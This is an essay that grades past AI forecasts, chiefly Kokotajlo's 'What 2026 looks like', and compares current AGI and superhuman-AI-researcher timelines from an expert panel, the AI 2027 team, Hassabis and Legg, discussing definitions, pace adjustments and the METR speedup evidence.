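Comparisons between forecasts of technology and forecasts of its effects usually involve different forecasters. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* largely avoids this problem, because he made both kinds of forecast in August 2021 by the same method. He wrote the most plausible story he could for 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that story had happened, and continued this way to 2026.

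Three of Kokotajlo's technical claims held up well. He predicted that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering, in arrangements he called "bureaucracies", which are much like today's agents. He estimated that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which was close. He also predicted that AI assistants would become useful for serious economic work in 2026, and they did.

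He wrongly expected companies to build the assistants by training models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI beat people at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had forecast.

Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions were much less accurate. He predicted that a surge of AI propaganda would begin by 2024, and that by 2026 the internet would have split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, with a Christian coalition offering its own email and social network. He also predicted that Kamala Harris would be elected after a campaign in which AI-driven persuasion played a large part. Harris lost in 2024, and the internet did not split in this way. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote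 AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed" on propaganda.

An independent grader reached a similar view in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Of 35 claims about 2022 to 2024, the grader judged 19 correct, nine partly correct and seven wrong. The share fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. The grader also thought the technical claims had done better than the social ones, but based this on skimming, and spent only about an hour on the whole exercise.

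Some of Kokotajlo's forecasts about things other than the technology also came true, which makes the comparison less clear. He foresaw a struggle over chips between the United States and China, though he dated it to 2024 and American export controls came in 2022. He also predicted that AI would not have accelerated world GDP growth by 2026. If anything, he underestimated use, since he expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots and now says the number is in the billions.

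### Why effects are harder to forecast

Kokotajlo could base his technical claims on measurements. He adapted his estimates of falling computing costs largely from Cotra's work. No comparable measurements of propaganda's influence existed then or exist now. He told Collier that the people who run bot networks don't publish their results, so the effect might be as large as he had predicted or close to nothing. Some of his misses are therefore less certain than his successes.

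He also had to guess what people would choose to do. In 2021 he saw technology companies using moderation to influence public debate and assumed they would keep doing so with better tools. Instead the practice became unpopular, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some company leaders backed Donald Trump. Knowing more about language models would not have helped him foresee these changes.

Revenue also depends on many people's choices, but forecasters could extrapolate it because it rose fairly smoothly, even if they chose too low a growth rate. Each new customer adds to an AI company's revenue whatever other customers do, whereas replacing a radiologist requires a hospital, a regulator, an insurer and whoever pays for the scan all to agree. If each of the four independently had a 70% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be 0.7⁴, or 24%, so a forecaster who thought each agreement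 likely could still be badly wrong about the outcome.

Outcomes that depend on very few people are no easier to forecast. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by the middle of 2026. Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. A decision like that can come in any month or never, and there is no earlier trend from which to forecast it.

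## What the record implies for current timelines

Current forecasts of human-level AI range from next year to the middle of the century. The dates furthest in the future come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panel members when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, named 2050 as the year. Superforecasters gave the same probability and named 2047.

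Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, expect much faster progress. In November 2026 they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good at AI research that a company would rather use it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They call this stage top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI.

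Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of what is now Google DeepMind, also give early dates. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in 2026. In November, Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

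| Forecaster | Event | Method | Forecast | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | AGI: a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, for at most five times the human cost | Judgement | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 years |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | Judgement | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 years |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Trends and a model | Probably in 2027 | Up to 14 months |
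| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Trends and a model | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Up to 14 months |
| Hassabis | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Judgement | 2028 or 2029 | 2 to 3 years |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do | Judgement | 65% before 2028 | 13 months |

Nathan Benaich, an investor, ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), asks how anyone will grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and he marked two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. He requires a prediction to meet all its conditions, not just the easiest, but that rule doesn't help grade "AGI 2027", which has no conditions.

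### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Hassabis and Legg mean different things by AGI, though both forecast it for about 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expects "full AGI", which could produce new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis's AGI is closer to Legg's full AGI. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, two to six years after Hassabis expects something similar.

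The panel's definition of AGI also partly explains why its date is late. The same experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, twenty years before they expect AGI. Their definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every desk occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short would be enough to delay AGI. The dates in earlier surveys of AI researchers also depended on the definition, with 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation.

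The panel's median date is even later without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Under that assumption, the experts' median forecasts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. They put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80%, so the overall chance by 2039 is 20% (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 forecasts, or about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

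Different definitions can't explain the gap between the panel and the *AI 2027* team, because TED-AI has to match top experts and so requires more ability than the panel's AGI. The panel's AGI must also be affordable, on sale and acknowledged by most of the panel, which could add some years but probably not two or three decades.

The *AI 2027* team also had six more months of evidence. But Kokotajlo and colleagues had published earlier forecasts in April 2026, just before the panel answered. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was then mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. In February, they had expected superintelligence roughly one and two years after that stage, respectively. Adding those intervals puts superintelligence at about mid-2029 and mid-2032, around two decades before the panel's median for a less demanding target. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how fast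 AI will improve.

Forecasters can disagree widely even when they share a definition and a model. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published three team members' separate forecasts of when the Automated Coder would arrive. The medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% sure only that it would arrive by October 2070.

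### Legg's date since 2009

Legg has kept almost the same date for seventeen years. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that Legg expected human-level AI in about 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2011 he left his forecast unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean, barring something like a nuclear war. In an interview from around that time, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

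Many other forecasters have always put human-level AI about twenty years away, but Legg's predicted wait has shrunk over the years. His target may also have become easier, because he used to forecast "human level" AI, which he admitted was a vague term, and now forecasts a minimal version with a fuller one to follow.

Legg based his date for humanlike intelligence partly on his expectation that computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second would be commonplace by 2020. The first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test did so only in 2022. Legg may still turn out to be right about the date, whereas Moravec got the date wrong despite predicting computer speed correctly.

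In 2011 Legg also forecast a "proto-AGI" within eight years, a deadline that has now passed. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and to solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary programs for each ability but had not combined them in one system. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could describe pictures, hold a conversation and control a robot arm, but it could not process sound. Legg was therefore a few years too early, which is a good result for a forecast made before neural networks could recognise photographs well. It is still only one forecaster's record, and people remember it partly because his main date is now so close.

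### Two forecasts placed in their classes

The panel's 2050 and the *AI 2027* team's 2027 differ in almost every way that forecasts can:

| | Panel experts: AGI in 2050 | Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | General ability | One broad profession |
| Forecaster | A mixed panel of experts | Specialists in AI forecasting |
| Method | Judgement | Trends, with a judged threshold |
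| Lead time | 24 years | Up to 14 months |
| Direction | Will happen | Will happen soon |

The record contains conflicting evidence about the panel's forecast. Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early, which is a reason to expect a date later than 2050. But experts have underestimated AI since 2022, and researchers who expected AI to take about three decades to solve a Millennium Prize Problem saw it solve one in 21 months, which is a reason to expect an earlier date. The forecast's long lead time doesn't favour either direction, but it suggests the error could be large.

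Lifland and colleagues forecast over a short lead time using measured trends, and forecasts with those features have the best record on timing. But people who work closely on general AI tend to expect it soon, and progress has so far been slower than in the team's 2025 scenario. A research job also includes choosing which problems to work on, which is harder to test than solving a given problem. On the other hand, the dates in the team's more recent forecasts for coding and research have been too late.

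The size of an old error is a poor guide to correcting the panel's forecast, because the record doesn't show which old error the panel is repeating. The first chess forecast gave ten years for something that took forty. If the panel's forecast of 24 years is too short by the same factor of four, the corrected date is about 2122. The researchers' forecast for the Millennium Prize was too long by a factor of about 17, and the same error in the panel's forecast would move the date to the autumn of 2027.

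Milder corrections have the same weakness. Todd's rule is that when a company leader says six months, it means six to 18. Applied to Hassabis's two to three years, the rule gives a range of two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. Todd found the rule by looking back over only 18 months, so he could not test it on forecasts with longer lead times. Corrections also work only if forecasters keep making the same mistakes, which good forecasters try to avoid.

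### Converting a pace into dates

The *AI 2027* team has a more systematic way of correcting its own forecast, which is to stretch the scenario's dates to match the measured pace:

Expected date = publication date + months in the scenario / pace

AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarises the scenario, which has AI completely automating coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion in late 2027. The team calls the period from full coding automation to superintelligence the takeoff. It fills 2027 in the scenario, so it starts about 21 months after publication in April 2025 and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 21/0.65 = 32 months and 33/0.65 = 51 months. This reproduces the takeoff that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in February 2026, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their July figure of 75% and two other paces give these dates:

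| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Raising the pace from 65% to 75% brings the end of the takeoff forward by about seven months. The scenario was already meant as a fast case. A member of the team told Astral Codex Ten's readers to treat it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

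The calculation assumes that events will follow the scenario's order and proceed at a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured that pace mostly over 2025, when AI had sped up AI research only a little. The scenario's 2027 depends on AI speeding up that research enormously, so the measured pace is weak evidence of how fast this most important stage would go.

It also assumes that companies can keep adding computing power and staff at the same rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected both to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this with their model moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, which would make the dates earlier again.

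A single figure for the pace also hides large differences between the measures behind it. At the scenario's speed, AI would have an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about seven hours, it is four doublings short, or 16 months behind at one doubling every four months. But the scenario's leading company earns $55 billion a year in 2026, and Anthropic had already passed that by September. A forecaster relying only on time horizons would therefore get a much later date than one relying only on revenue.

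### Medians that moved later and then earlier

The team has also changed its medians substantially. Kokotajlo's show this best because he has published them often, although he has changed the event he forecasts:

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
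| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In 2025 he moved his dates later. ryan_greenblatt noted that progress that year was faster than the long-run rate but brought no very large jumps. In 2026 he moved them earlier as new models kept up the faster trend in coding. The sharpest change came after METR reported in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase, and Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

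Lifland shortened his timeline even more. In August he expected the Automated Coder in January 2030, but by November he thought AI would probably reach the more demanding researcher stage in 2027.

Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice. Forecast dates that always move the same way, as the speech researchers' did between 1997 and 2009, are a warning sign because readers could predict the next change. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways, but by two to three years each way in under two years, so anyone planning around his latest median should expect it to change again.

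Lifland and colleagues checked their new forecast with several methods. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic, and an error about Anthropic would affect all of those.

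### Whether the old record still applies

There are two good reasons to think the record is out of date. One is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. In 1965, I. J. Good predicted that machines would design better machines, but he had no way to measure it. If METR's estimate is right, progress over the next few years will be faster than researchers' past rate. The other is that forecasters of general ability now have data to extrapolate, such as time horizons, surveys of how much AI speeds up engineers, and company figures on the share of research tasks that AI can do. The computer scientists Michie surveyed in 1972 had no series of measurements relevant to adult human intelligence.

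Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes what this implies. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but changed his mind on reflection. His most important objection is that METR studied only AI research. People who expect general AI to take a long time often think that progress in other fields will depend on collecting data in those fields, which even a superhuman AI researcher could not do from inside an AI company. METR's report contains no evidence on this, so it should not change their minds.

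He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule out this extra computing power as a major cause. In one published model, doubling the usual growth in computing power for experiments makes progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

The evidence from staff is also weak. In informal polls, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the reported speedup had reached 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher was willing to give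 up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli converts this to a gain of about 1.3 times.

That figure probably understates AI's total effect, because OpenAI asked people to compare the best models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true gain to be somewhat higher. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows how little outsiders know about the quantity that the earliest dates depend on. A few companies hold the best evidence, and neither emoji polls nor hypothetical trades measure output.

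In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, and that many should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He also lists six things that people may mean by "timelines", from the first system with a given ability to the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

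Nardo worries less about the technical trends than about everything else that will decide the dates. He bases this partly on how the forecasts have changed. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* quickly and alone, and it described a single future in detail, five years ahead. For *AI 2027* he had a team and months of modelling and looked only two years ahead, yet the team now gives wide ranges of dates and separate forecasts for whether companies agree to slow down. Nardo concludes that politics has become more important and that the team has no method for predicting it. The wide ranges are not in themselves a fault, since a forecaster who is honest about uncertainty scores better than one who is precise and wrong.

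Politics affects the dates directly. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Suppose the chance is 60% under this assumption. Nobody has a trend line for estimating the chance of a slowdown long enough to push the event past 2027, but suppose it is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, so an event that is likely on technical grounds becomes slightly unlikely.

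### Forecasts that come due by 2030

Several forecasts on which these people disagree will come due in the next few years:

| Event | Deadline | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's test | End of 2028 | Medians of 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) and 2037 (public) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Likely (Lifland and colleagues); a little under 50% (Mowshowitz) |
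| TED-AI | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% (Lifland and colleagues); unlikely (Tadepalli) |
| Minimal AGI | End of 2027 | 65% (Legg) |
| Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | End of 2030 | Well under 20%, judging by the experts' other dates |

The eight-hour question has the clearest resolution rule and may be settled first. If the 80% horizon is already near seven hours, it should pass eight well before 2028. That would be further evidence that forecasters underestimate measured trends, but it would not show that general ability is close. If AI passes eight hours in 2027 and most of the panel still sees no AGI at the end of 2030, the benchmarks probably leave out something important. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives and TED-AI does not follow within a couple of years, Tadepalli's point about data from other fields will look much stronger.

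The questions about 2027 are harder to settle. Legg's proposed test for AGI requires a system to pass all the typical human tasks and then hold up while people with full access to it spend months looking for weak points. A system would have to be ready by about the middle of 2027 to complete this test before 2028. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic of the *AI 2027* scenario predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's report may already have refuted this, depending on what "meaningfully" means.

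A superhuman AI researcher is difficult to recognise from outside because the definition depends on what a company would prefer, and no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to demonstrate that preference. OpenAI's question about trading away colleagues offers a partial substitute. If OpenAI asked its researchers every year what share of their colleagues they would give up rather than have no AI, their answers should approach 100% as AI neared the superhuman level.

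The arrival of such a system in 2027 would also be stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose one view of AI progress gives the system a 60% chance of arriving that year, a more sceptical view gives it 10%, and a reader starts out 50% confident in each. If the system arrives, the reader's confidence in the first view should rise to 86% (0.6/0.7). If it does not, that confidence should fall only to 31% (0.4/1.3).
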